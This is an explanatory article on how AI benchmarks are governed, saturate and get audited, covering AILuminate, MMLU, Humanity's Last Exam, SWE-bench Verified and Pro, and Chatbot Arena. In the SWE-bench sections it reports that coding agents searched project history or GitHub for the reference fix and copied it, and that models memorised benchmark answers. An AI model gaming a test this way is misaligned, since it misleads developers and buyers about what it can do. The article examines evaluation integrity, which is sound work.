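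MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first English results for 15 systems from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and the research institute Ai2. None received Excellent. Anthropic's two Claude models, Google's Gemma 2 9b and one of Microsoft's Phi models received Very Good. Eight systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, received Good, two Mistral systems received Fair, and Ai2's OLMo received Poor. Both Mistral systems rose to Good when MLCommons tested them with output moderation, so a grade can depend on the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself.

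Developers do not appear to have included the grades in their launches. MLCommons permits them to quote an official grade, but its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require them to include the exact test version, the language, the retrieval date and a trademark notice. The guidelines also ban publishing practice results or comparing grades with those from other benchmarks. Timing was probably a bigger obstacle, since the first graded models were already on the market. A developer that wants a grade for launch day has to arrange an official test before release.

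Developers can also keep their models out of the safety results. The French results cover only three systems, and MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA as eligible but missing because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked to have the results left out. NVIDIA enters every MLPerf training test, where its chips usually win on speed, but it has less to gain from a safety grade, and a poor one could embarrass it.

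### Would joint rules work for tests of ability?

SPEC's task was easier because it measured speed, a physical quantity with a unit that all vendors accepted. They could still disagree about which programs to run, and SPEC's members had to debate how to average their ratios. Some tests of model ability have a measure that is almost as clear, such as mathematics problems with a single answer or coding tasks that a program can check. For open-ended writing or safety, developers must first agree on what a good response is, and then on who or what will judge it.

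Hardware buyers also had strong reasons to demand common figures. Trying out several computers was expensive, and a buyer who chose badly was stuck with the wrong one for years. Some buyers can now also rely on a government label, because since 2013 the US Environmental Protection Agency has required testing with SPEC's server efficiency tool for ENERGY STAR certification. A company choosing a language model can often test several on its own work in a day and switch later, so it needs a common score less. Demand for common safety scores may be stronger, because rare failures would not show up in a short trial.

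Repeatability looks like the easiest condition to meet. Model responses vary from run to run, but evaluators can ask more questions or repeat them and report the uncertainty, as MLPerf does with training times. Contamination is a harder problem. MLPerf can publish its tests because a system still has to do the training, however well its engineers know the task. A test of knowledge or reasoning usually has to keep its questions secret so that models aren't trained on them.

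MLPerf's most useful safeguard is review by competitors, which is harder when test prompts are secret. AILuminate gives developers a final grade report but no record of the official prompts their models failed, because releasing the prompts would spoil the test. A developer that disputes its grade can ask MLCommons to investigate but cannot check the evidence for its own grade or a rival's. A joint test of model ability would therefore need an independent examiner that all the competitors trust. They could still write the scoring formula and harness rules together and inspect both in public.

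### What joint control costs

Consortia can be slow. SPEC replaced its first processor suite after just over two years and its second after three, but the 2006 suite lasted until 2017. When MLCommons launched AILuminate, it promised Chinese and Hindi versions for early 2025, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Launches AILuminate Benchmark to Measure Safety of LLMs* (2024). A later MLCommons page, written after the French version became available, still lists both as in development. A firm that runs its own leaderboard can add a test without waiting for a committee. MLPerf Training's changes in three successive rounds suggest that joint governance can keep up when members want new tests, though its working groups did not have to keep those tests secret from the competitors.

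Established companies also have more say than newcomers or customers because they can spare engineers for the working groups that help decide which tasks count. MLCommons says that AILuminate's open process and outside prompt writers limit this influence, and that companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. The Intel case is a reason to doubt the claim about incentives, since a short-term advantage can be enough to motivate cheating. Hidden prompts and public rules are stronger protections, but they do not stop members from favouring tests of hazards that their models already handle well.

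Competitors who set rules together must also comply with competition law. Agreeing on how to measure a product is usually lawful because it helps buyers compare products. The risk rises if members use the rules to exclude a rival or agree to withhold figures that buyers want. AI developers would need more legal care if they jointly promised to stop reporting an old benchmark than if they published a better one together and left each company free to report either.

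## From GLUE to MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam: general tests that saturated

Since 2018, various groups of researchers have published general tests for comparing language models, most of them harder than the last. Developers have decided for themselves which to report, and no consortium like SPEC or MLCommons chose the tests.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) scored models by their average on nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Singh and colleagues released it in 2018 with a public leaderboard. Crowd workers given brief training averaged 87.1 on the same tasks, and by July 2019 the best model had scored 88.4.

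The six researchers who created GLUE and two colleagues had by then released SuperGLUE, subtitled "a stickier benchmark". It kept the format but used harder tasks, and its human baseline was 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed that baseline with 90.3 in January 2021, about 20 months after SuperGLUE appeared.

Replacing GLUE with SuperGLUE was the simplest change in the series because the same people ran both tests. Teams could submit to SuperGLUE much as they had to GLUE, and nobody had to persuade a rival to switch first.

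Either test could still be useful after models passed the human baseline, because two models can both exceed the human score and still differ reliably from each other. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because such scores are often missing or measured inconsistently.

### MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020, consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent.

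A change in the models explains MMLU's arrival better than SuperGLUE's saturation can, because MMLU came out four months before a model beat SuperGLUE's human baseline. SuperGLUE supplied training examples for each task, whereas GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt. MMLU tested that ability across many subjects. Developers adopted it one after another, without anyone declaring it the successor to SuperGLUE. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), MMLU scores by then featured prominently in the evaluation of almost every language model.

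Machine learning researchers had converged on shared datasets before. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that research communities across the field were concentrating on fewer datasets, many of them from a few elite institutions. Ott and colleagues (2022) studied scores on such datasets and, as Akhtar and colleagues summarize the work, found that scores on popular benchmarks often rise quickly after release and then level off as models converge on similar solutions. A shared test lets everyone compare results, but it also becomes less useful to everyone at about the same time.

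Developers kept reporting MMLU scores after they levelled off at around 90 percent. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, a podcast episode with the maintainer of a leaderboard for open models, noted that leading labs were still using MMLU in their marketing. Its hosts suspected that scores much above 90 percent reflected memorisation.

### Different scores under the same name

Developers who reported MMLU scores used the same questions but ran the test in different ways. The problem became public in 2023 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The leaderboard's MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA was far below the one in Meta's paper, and below the score of Falcon, a rival model from Abu Dhabi. Yao Fu, a researcher at the Allen Institute, then tested both models without special prompting and found LLaMA ahead, as Analytics India Magazine reported.

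To find the cause, Hugging Face's engineers ran the same models through three programs and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* MMLU's original program compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if the model was more likely to write something else. HELM, from Stanford, has the model write its answer and gives credit only if it writes the correct letter. The leaderboard's program, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The prompts also differed, but only in details such as an extra space or the word "Choices".

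| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B on MMLU when tested with the benchmark's original code, but 3.9 points lower with EleutherAI's. GPT-NeoX-20B did little better than guessing with the original code and with Stanford's HELM, but scored at least seven points higher with EleutherAI's code.

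Contributors to EleutherAI's program rewrote it to match the original program, and Hugging Face began running every model again. Hugging Face did not need Meta or Falcon's developer to agree, because it had the models themselves. Companies that offer a model only through an online service do not always reveal the probabilities that the original program needs.

Google's launch of Gemini in December 2023 raised a similar problem between two closed models. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score using 32 sampled chains of reasoning per question with GPT-4's score using five worked examples in the prompt. In a chain of reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Sampling many chains helps because the most common answer can be right even when most chains are wrong. For example, if 14 of 32 chains reach the right option and 6 reach each of the three wrong options, a chain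 picked at random is right 44 percent of the time, but the most common answer is correct.

The gap between those two scores therefore reflected differences in both the models and the harnesses. Reporting the best score a model can reach with extra computation is fine, as long as the rival model gets the same help. Stanford CRFM cited Google's comparison as an example of non-standard prompting when it launched its own MMLU leaderboard, which gave every model the same simple prompts and published all the prompts and responses.

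The choice of harness looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than the choice of test does, because a developer gets a higher score with a more generous harness whatever harness its rival uses.

### Harder successors

Several groups wrote harder tests without agreeing on which should replace MMLU. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. GPT-4 scored 38.8 percent on it at the time. MMLU-Pro, which Wang, Ma and colleagues published in 2024, offers up to ten options per question instead of four, so guesses are right much less often.

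Hugging Face adopted both when it rebuilt its leaderboard in 2024. It explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and two other tests, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. Its decision applied only to its own ranking, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still report what they liked.

Neither successor stayed difficult for long. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, by August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94.1 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and Claude Opus 5 had scored 91.6 on MMLU-Pro. The following month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index because it considered the test saturated.

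The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, organised a more ambitious test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and released it in early 2025. Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, was among its authors. The journal Nature published their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026. In it, the organisers wrote that they wanted a new test because leading models exceeded 90 percent on MMLU, which limited what anyone could learn from it.

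The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship to people who wrote accepted questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. They first tested each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees cut to 6,000 and then to a public set of 2,500. The organisers also kept a private set to check whether developers were overfitting to the public one.

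Further corrections to *Humanity's Last Exam* followed its release. Scale AI's page for the test describes a bounty for finding errors and a search for questions that a model could answer only with web access. Human reviewers then removed the ones that were easy to look up.

At first, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and its o1 model 8.0 percent. These scores were within the range of 0.1 to 10 percent that El Filali and Bedar recommend for a new benchmark, so that it has room to measure progress. The HLE paper acknowledges that the filtering was partly responsible for the low scores. Questions got into the test because particular models had failed them, so a new model of equal ability should score somewhat higher than those models did. Some of the early improvement may have been an artefact of the filtering.

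The later improvement is too large to dismiss in this way. GPT-5 scored 25.3 percent in the same paper. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1 percent, based on the firm's own runs. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7 percent, but it used tools, so its higher score does not show that the newer model is worse. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

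HLE also records how confident models say they are in each answer, and the early models tested were usually confident and wrong. But in its accuracy score, as in MMLU's, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Whether such replacements are inevitable depends partly on why tests saturate. The study by Akhtar and colleagues covers GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE. They started with text benchmarks that appeared in at least five developer documents, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Of the 29 benchmarks they classed as highly or very highly saturated, 14 had an index of 0.9 or more.

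The index measures how closely the top five models cluster, not whether they have solved the test. LiveBench, which regularly changes its questions, scored 0.99 on the index although its leading models got only about 79 percent of the test right. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for tests where scores are also near the ceiling. They admit the two are often hard to tell apart, and their formula does not separate them because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling.

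The index uses the square root of the number of questions, as in the chemistry example, so HLE's 2,500 questions count as 50. The last column below recalculates the study's five worked examples using the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index using all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
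| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues report that most benchmarks that change category under a different setting move only to a neighbouring category. Three of these five move further. MATH-500 falls from "very high" to "low", even though its top five models all score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent.

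Because of the square root, the study's published calculation also fails to support its conclusion about HLE. Akhtar and colleagues say HLE still separates the best models well. They put the standard error of the gap between the top five models at 9.3 points. Under their own 95 percent criterion, the gap would have to be 1.96 times that, or about 18 points, but it was 11.4. Using all 2,500 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points and the gap is clearly significant, so their conclusion is still sound.

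Age is the study's main explanation for saturation, but the evidence is suggestive but weak. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce a test's standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

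Like hidden test data, several other properties mattered less than the researchers had expected:

- The 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, were about as saturated as the 31 that ask for free-form answers.
- Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the difference.
- Citation counts had no significant association with saturation after the researchers controlled for age, and neither did the number of developer documents that used a benchmark. Most of the sample had already passed a popularity filter, which would make such an effect hard to see.

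Expert-written tests held up better than others of a similar age. That is encouraging for Humanity's Last Exam, but the comparison cannot show that expert authorship was the cause.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors state in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Such a rule would give developers a common signal to move on from the old version, though benchmark authors still could not force anyone to follow it.

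### Silent retirement

MMLU fell out of use without any decision comparable to SPEC's vote to replace its first suite. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* examined the published results of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and found no MMLU score for any of them. Their developers had also left out MATH-500.

Developers could move from MMLU to HLE without a common signal or a penalty because they did not have to give up the old score to report the new one. A launch table has room for both. The first developer to add HLE could still show how its model compared with others on MMLU, and a low HLE score did little harm when every rival's was low too. Once the leading models all scored about 90 percent on MMLU, developers could drop it without losing an advantage. Changing a scoring rule is different because it alters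 the headline score itself.

Without current MMLU results from the leading developers, other developers have trouble showing how their models compare. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6 on MMLU, which looks close to the frontier, but readers cannot check. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Sarvam-105B scored 11.2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7. Newcomers can avoid misleading comparisons by also reporting harder tests, but the results will be less flattering.

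According to the same assessment, a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or how it wants to present its model, rather than because the test has saturated. Claude Opus 5, for example, had the highest score among the surveyed models on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, but Anthropic published no results for three other coding tests for which GPT-5.6 Sol has published scores. The missing results do not show whether Claude Opus 5 would have done badly on those tests.

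Rivals' reports can help explain why a developer omits a test. When four competitors all omit a test on which the best models had already reached 90 percent, saturation is the most likely reason. Readers have more reason to be suspicious when one developer omits a test that its rivals still report and that still distinguishes between their models. An outside evaluator with access to the model can check by running the test.

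## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test promoted and then dropped by OpenAI

Developers stopped reporting MMLU without announcing it, but OpenAI publicly withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI released the test in August 2024. In February 2026, it urged other developers to abandon the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder one from Scale AI. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. Anthropic was still reporting both tests in late July.

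### How a SWE-bench task works

The original SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released in 2023, turns past repairs to real software into test questions. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a user reports a problem, called an issue, a contributor submits a change that fixes it, along with tests to show the fix works.

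OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The model must edit the code without seeing the contributor's fix or the tests. Grading software then runs two sets of tests. The repair tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the contributor's fix, check whether the model has solved the problem. The regression tests, which pass both before and after the contributor's fix, check whether the model has broken anything else.

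A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every test in both sets. If a task has 3 repair tests and 40 regression tests, a model that passes 42 of the 43 gets no credit. The headline score is the percentage of tasks solved.

This makes grading easy, but contributors wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every fix that would work. In one task, a user reports that an option in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, has no effect. The repair test requires a warning with the exact wording that the contributors agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

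### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how much its models could do without supervision, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. Tasks that no model could pass made the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether its issue was clear enough and whether its tests would reject valid solutions.

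OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three people who reviewed it found a serious problem. That removed 68.3 percent of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose 500. It kept as many of the harder ones as it could, but only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the new set with the best open-source harness, compared with 16 percent of the original. Easier tasks could explain part of that rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

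Other developers had little reason to resist SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench team had worked on it with OpenAI, and OpenAI published all the reviewers' ratings. A developer that switched could keep most of its setup and would probably report a higher score.

Scores on the test soon became a standard part of model launches. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) opened with the model's score of 74.9 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers of open-weight models were also competing for small leads on the test. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

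### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the test. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged.

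*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). In 49 problems the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the solution. In 26 they were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code, and its tool pyreverse draws diagrams of how the code is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable should hold. If the code marked the variable "a" as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

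A programmer could add this in several ways. The contributor who fixed the issue wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If a model gives its helper another name, or does not write one, Python stops with an import error before the tests check any diagrams. The name `get_annotation` does not appear in the issue, so a model can fail the task even if its diagrams are correct.

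One task comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs. The tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The audit established that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent, had material flaws. The Decoder reported the figure as 59.4 percent of all 500 tasks, but that percentage applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 often failed them, and a faulty test is one reason a model fails, so flawed tasks were more likely to be in that sample. o3 consistently passed the other 362, so their tests probably do not reject correct work. Those tests could still accept incomplete solutions, which an audit of failures would miss.

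OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. A model that failed all 82 of these tasks could score no more than 83.6 percent. Yet R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released that June. It failed about 22 tasks overall, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic, or newer models had become better at guessing unstated requirements, or the models had seen the answers.

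### Signs of memorised answers

Developers commonly train models on public code, including the projects that SWE-bench draws on. When OpenAI released Verified, it warned that contamination was likely. OpenAI later noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the model's written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the issue did not mention. The detail appeared in the project's later release notes.

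OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to get each model to reproduce what it had memorized. Another model judged how much each had reproduced, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given the answer away. For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the contributor's fix or specific wording from the task description.

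OpenAI's examples show that contamination affected models from different developers, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that remembered a fix might also have been able to work it out.

In a footnote to its April 2026 launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said its own screens for memorisation had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of the test. The new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 held when Anthropic excluded those problems. This is useful evidence of progress between Anthropic models, but it doesn't help a buyer compare Anthropic's models with Google's, which may have memorised different tasks.

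OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and recommended that other developers report SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 professional code repositories, according to the technology blog devtake, and 731 of them are public. The public tasks cover four programming languages and generally require longer work than those in Verified. OpenAI had also found some contamination in Pro when it questioned models, but less often than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

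### Who followed

Leading developers had begun reporting SWE-bench Pro scores before OpenAI recommended the test. Anthropic covered both Verified and Pro in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models OpenAI questioned. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it put the model's Pro score near the top of the results table, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported scores for both tests. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, gives a Verified score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, citing Google's published card.

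The table below shows what three developers reported. "Yes" means that the developer's document covers the test.

| Period | Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's February audit | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 51.6 |
| | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 80 | 55.6 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 80.6 | 54.2, as listed by OpenAI |
| February to July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes |
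| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No | 58.6 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| After OpenAI's July retraction | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No | 64.6 |
| | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | No | Yes |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Not in main table | Not in main table |

Anthropic continued to report Verified in April and June, after OpenAI had advised dropping it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, has a section covering both Verified and Pro. The corresponding section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers Pro but not Verified.

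OpenAI's criticism may have contributed to that change, but saturation explains it at least as well. Anthropic's models had already reached 95 percent, so the next model could improve only slightly. A developer with the highest score also has good reason to keep a test in its launch materials until little room for improvement remains.

Some outside evaluators continued using Verified too. Epoch AI, a research group, lists 83 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

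The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which helped organise Humanity's Last Exam, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that models were approaching the ceiling on earlier tests and that developers were already switching. It does not cite OpenAI's audit as a reason.

CAIS also ran the models itself, using the same harness for each. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7 to 53.4 percent in the developers' own figures, but Claude Opus 4.6 led by 56.7 to 50.5 percent in CAIS's runs. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7 percent when CAIS ran it with OpenAI's own Codex harness, so the harness accounts for more than half of the gap between OpenAI's figure and CAIS's. Differences in harness had also caused MMLU scores to diverge.

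While setting up these runs, CAIS also found that models could search a project's saved history or GitHub for the contributor's fix and copy it. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to cheat.

### OpenAI withdraws its advice

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best score on them had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. For each of these, AI agents ran tests and inspected the project's code, and then a researcher made the final judgement. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

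The agent-assisted review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. The human reviewers counted 249, or 34.1 percent. Both reviews found tests that were too strict, tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, and task descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specified one space while the hidden test required two.

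These percentages apply to all 731 public tasks in Pro, unlike the 59.4 percent from February. The comparable figure for Verified as a whole is at least 16.4 percent. OpenAI therefore found a larger share of broken tasks in Pro, which it had recommended, than in Verified, which it had rejected. Pro may not be the worse test, because the July audit also looked for lax tests, which the February audit could easily have missed. Still, OpenAI checked Pro for contamination before recommending it and audited the tasks only afterwards.

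Strict tests lower scores unfairly, but lax tests raise them by giving models credit they have not earned. A model that failed all 200 tasks on the shorter list would score at most 72.6 percent. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least 56 of those tasks, whether through lax tests, good guesses or leaked fixes.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement. It asked the evaluation community to build new tests, with experienced software developers writing the tasks specifically for models. But *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, still included Pro scores for OpenAI's own models and its rivals'.

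### Was OpenAI dropping tests it was losing?

Some observers suspected a commercial motive. The Decoder pointed out in February that a contaminated test can make rivals, particularly open-weight models, look better, so OpenAI might gain from discrediting it. Reiter (2025) had already complained that large developers such as OpenAI tweaked benchmarks and leaderboard rules to raise their own scores, citing SWE-bench as an example.

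The scores give this suspicion some support, because both of OpenAI's changes of advice moved attention away from a test on which it trailed. In February, GPT-5.2 was less than a point below the record on Verified. On Pro, it scored 55.6 percent, ahead of the 53.4 percent that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest Opus model. By July, OpenAI had fallen behind on Pro, where GPT-5.6 Sol was almost 16 points below Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's launch table that month also included DeepSWE, another coding test, where GPT-5.6 Sol led the best Claude model listed by 72.7 to 69.7 percent.

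OpenAI's complaints had substance, which counts against the suspicion. Anyone can check that the pylint test imports a function not named in the issue. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, three weeks before the retraction, after it found models copying fixes. OpenAI also kept publishing the Pro comparison it was losing, which a company that only wanted to hide a bad result would not have done.

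Honest audits can still be biased as a group if a developer looks for faults mainly in tests on which it trails competitors. OpenAI could counter the suspicion that it does this by auditing DeepSWE or another test on which it leads, and publishing the results in the same detail. Scale AI had reason to dispute an audit that classified almost a third of its public tasks as broken, but The Decoder's report on the retraction includes no response from the company.

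### What OpenAI could do alone

OpenAI could promote Verified because other developers could adopt it with almost no effort or expense. It could later discredit the test without anyone's permission because the tasks were public and it could afford to have engineers review them.

Rivals could still report Verified scores after the audit discredited the test. If Anthropic did, a reader who had missed the audit would see 95 percent for Anthropic and a blank for OpenAI. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage when it left Verified out of its own launches, but the disadvantage was small because OpenAI could still compare its models with Anthropic's on SWE-bench Pro.

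Choosing a lasting successor was harder. OpenAI did not control Pro, and endorsing it could not correct flawed tasks or stop models from copying fixes. OpenAI could have published only the tasks that passed review, as it did in 2024, but they would still have been public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

Developers have since moved toward newer tests without a recommendation from OpenAI. Anthropic covered DeepSWE in its July system card, about two weeks after OpenAI reported it. By November, the main results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* used FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 for coding and left out Verified, Pro and DeepSWE. The table includes scores for OpenAI's and Google's models, so buyers can still compare the three companies' models, but on tests Anthropic selected.

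### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a norm for whichever test comes next: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this norm, anyone publishing a score should also say how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, and which unstated requirements remain in the tests. They should describe any checks for leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should report a separate score for that part.

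OpenAI did much of this in 2024, when it published the reviewers' ratings. Ganhotra criticises the company for not publishing the task-by-task labels from either of its 2026 audits. Without them, nobody else can calculate a score on only the tasks that passed.

The missing labels could change a comparison considerably. Suppose models A and B each solve 400 of Verified's 500 tasks, so both score 80 percent. A solves 20 of the 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed, and B solves 60. On the remaining 418 tasks, A solves 380 and scores 90.9 percent, while B solves 340 and scores 81.3 percent, a gap of almost ten points.

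Ganhotra would apply the same standard to developers' private tests, which have become more common in launches. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on a coding test called Expert-SWE (Internal), but gave no scores for rivals and did not explain how it had built or checked the test. Private tests are a sensible defence against contamination, and OpenAI has called for more of them, but outsiders cannot check hidden tasks for problems like the one in pylint-4551. A developer could keep the tasks secret and still publish how it reviewed them, how many it rejected and why.

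The proposal is easier to adopt than a new benchmark because it keeps the old score. Anthropic and OpenAI have each taken a small step toward it without having to wait for the other. Anthropic added a footnote about memorisation, and OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its GPT-5.5 launch that labs had noted evidence of memorisation on Pro.

Publishing a second score is riskier for a developer, because removing the tasks its model has memorised may lower its score, and buyers could compare the result with a rival's unadjusted score. Leaderboard operators and test authors are better placed to start, since they can publish the labels once and calculate the adjusted score for every model they test.

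## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking whose operator rewrote the rules

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in spring 2023, and it is now a company called Arena. Users keep supplying new requests, so it has no fixed set of tasks, like SWE-bench Verified's, that can leak into training data. Its main problem has been private testing, in which a developer tries many versions of a model on the site and releases the one that scores best. In response, the operator has changed several rules for all developers at once, but it still allows private testing.

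### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a request and gets answers from two models, labeled only Model A and Model B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

A ranking by share of votes won would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The operator instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that also serves for rating players in sports and online games. It gives each model a positive strength π, and the probability that model A beats model B is π_A/(π_A + π_B). The leaderboard converts strengths to ratings on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the strength, so for ratings *R*:

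P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

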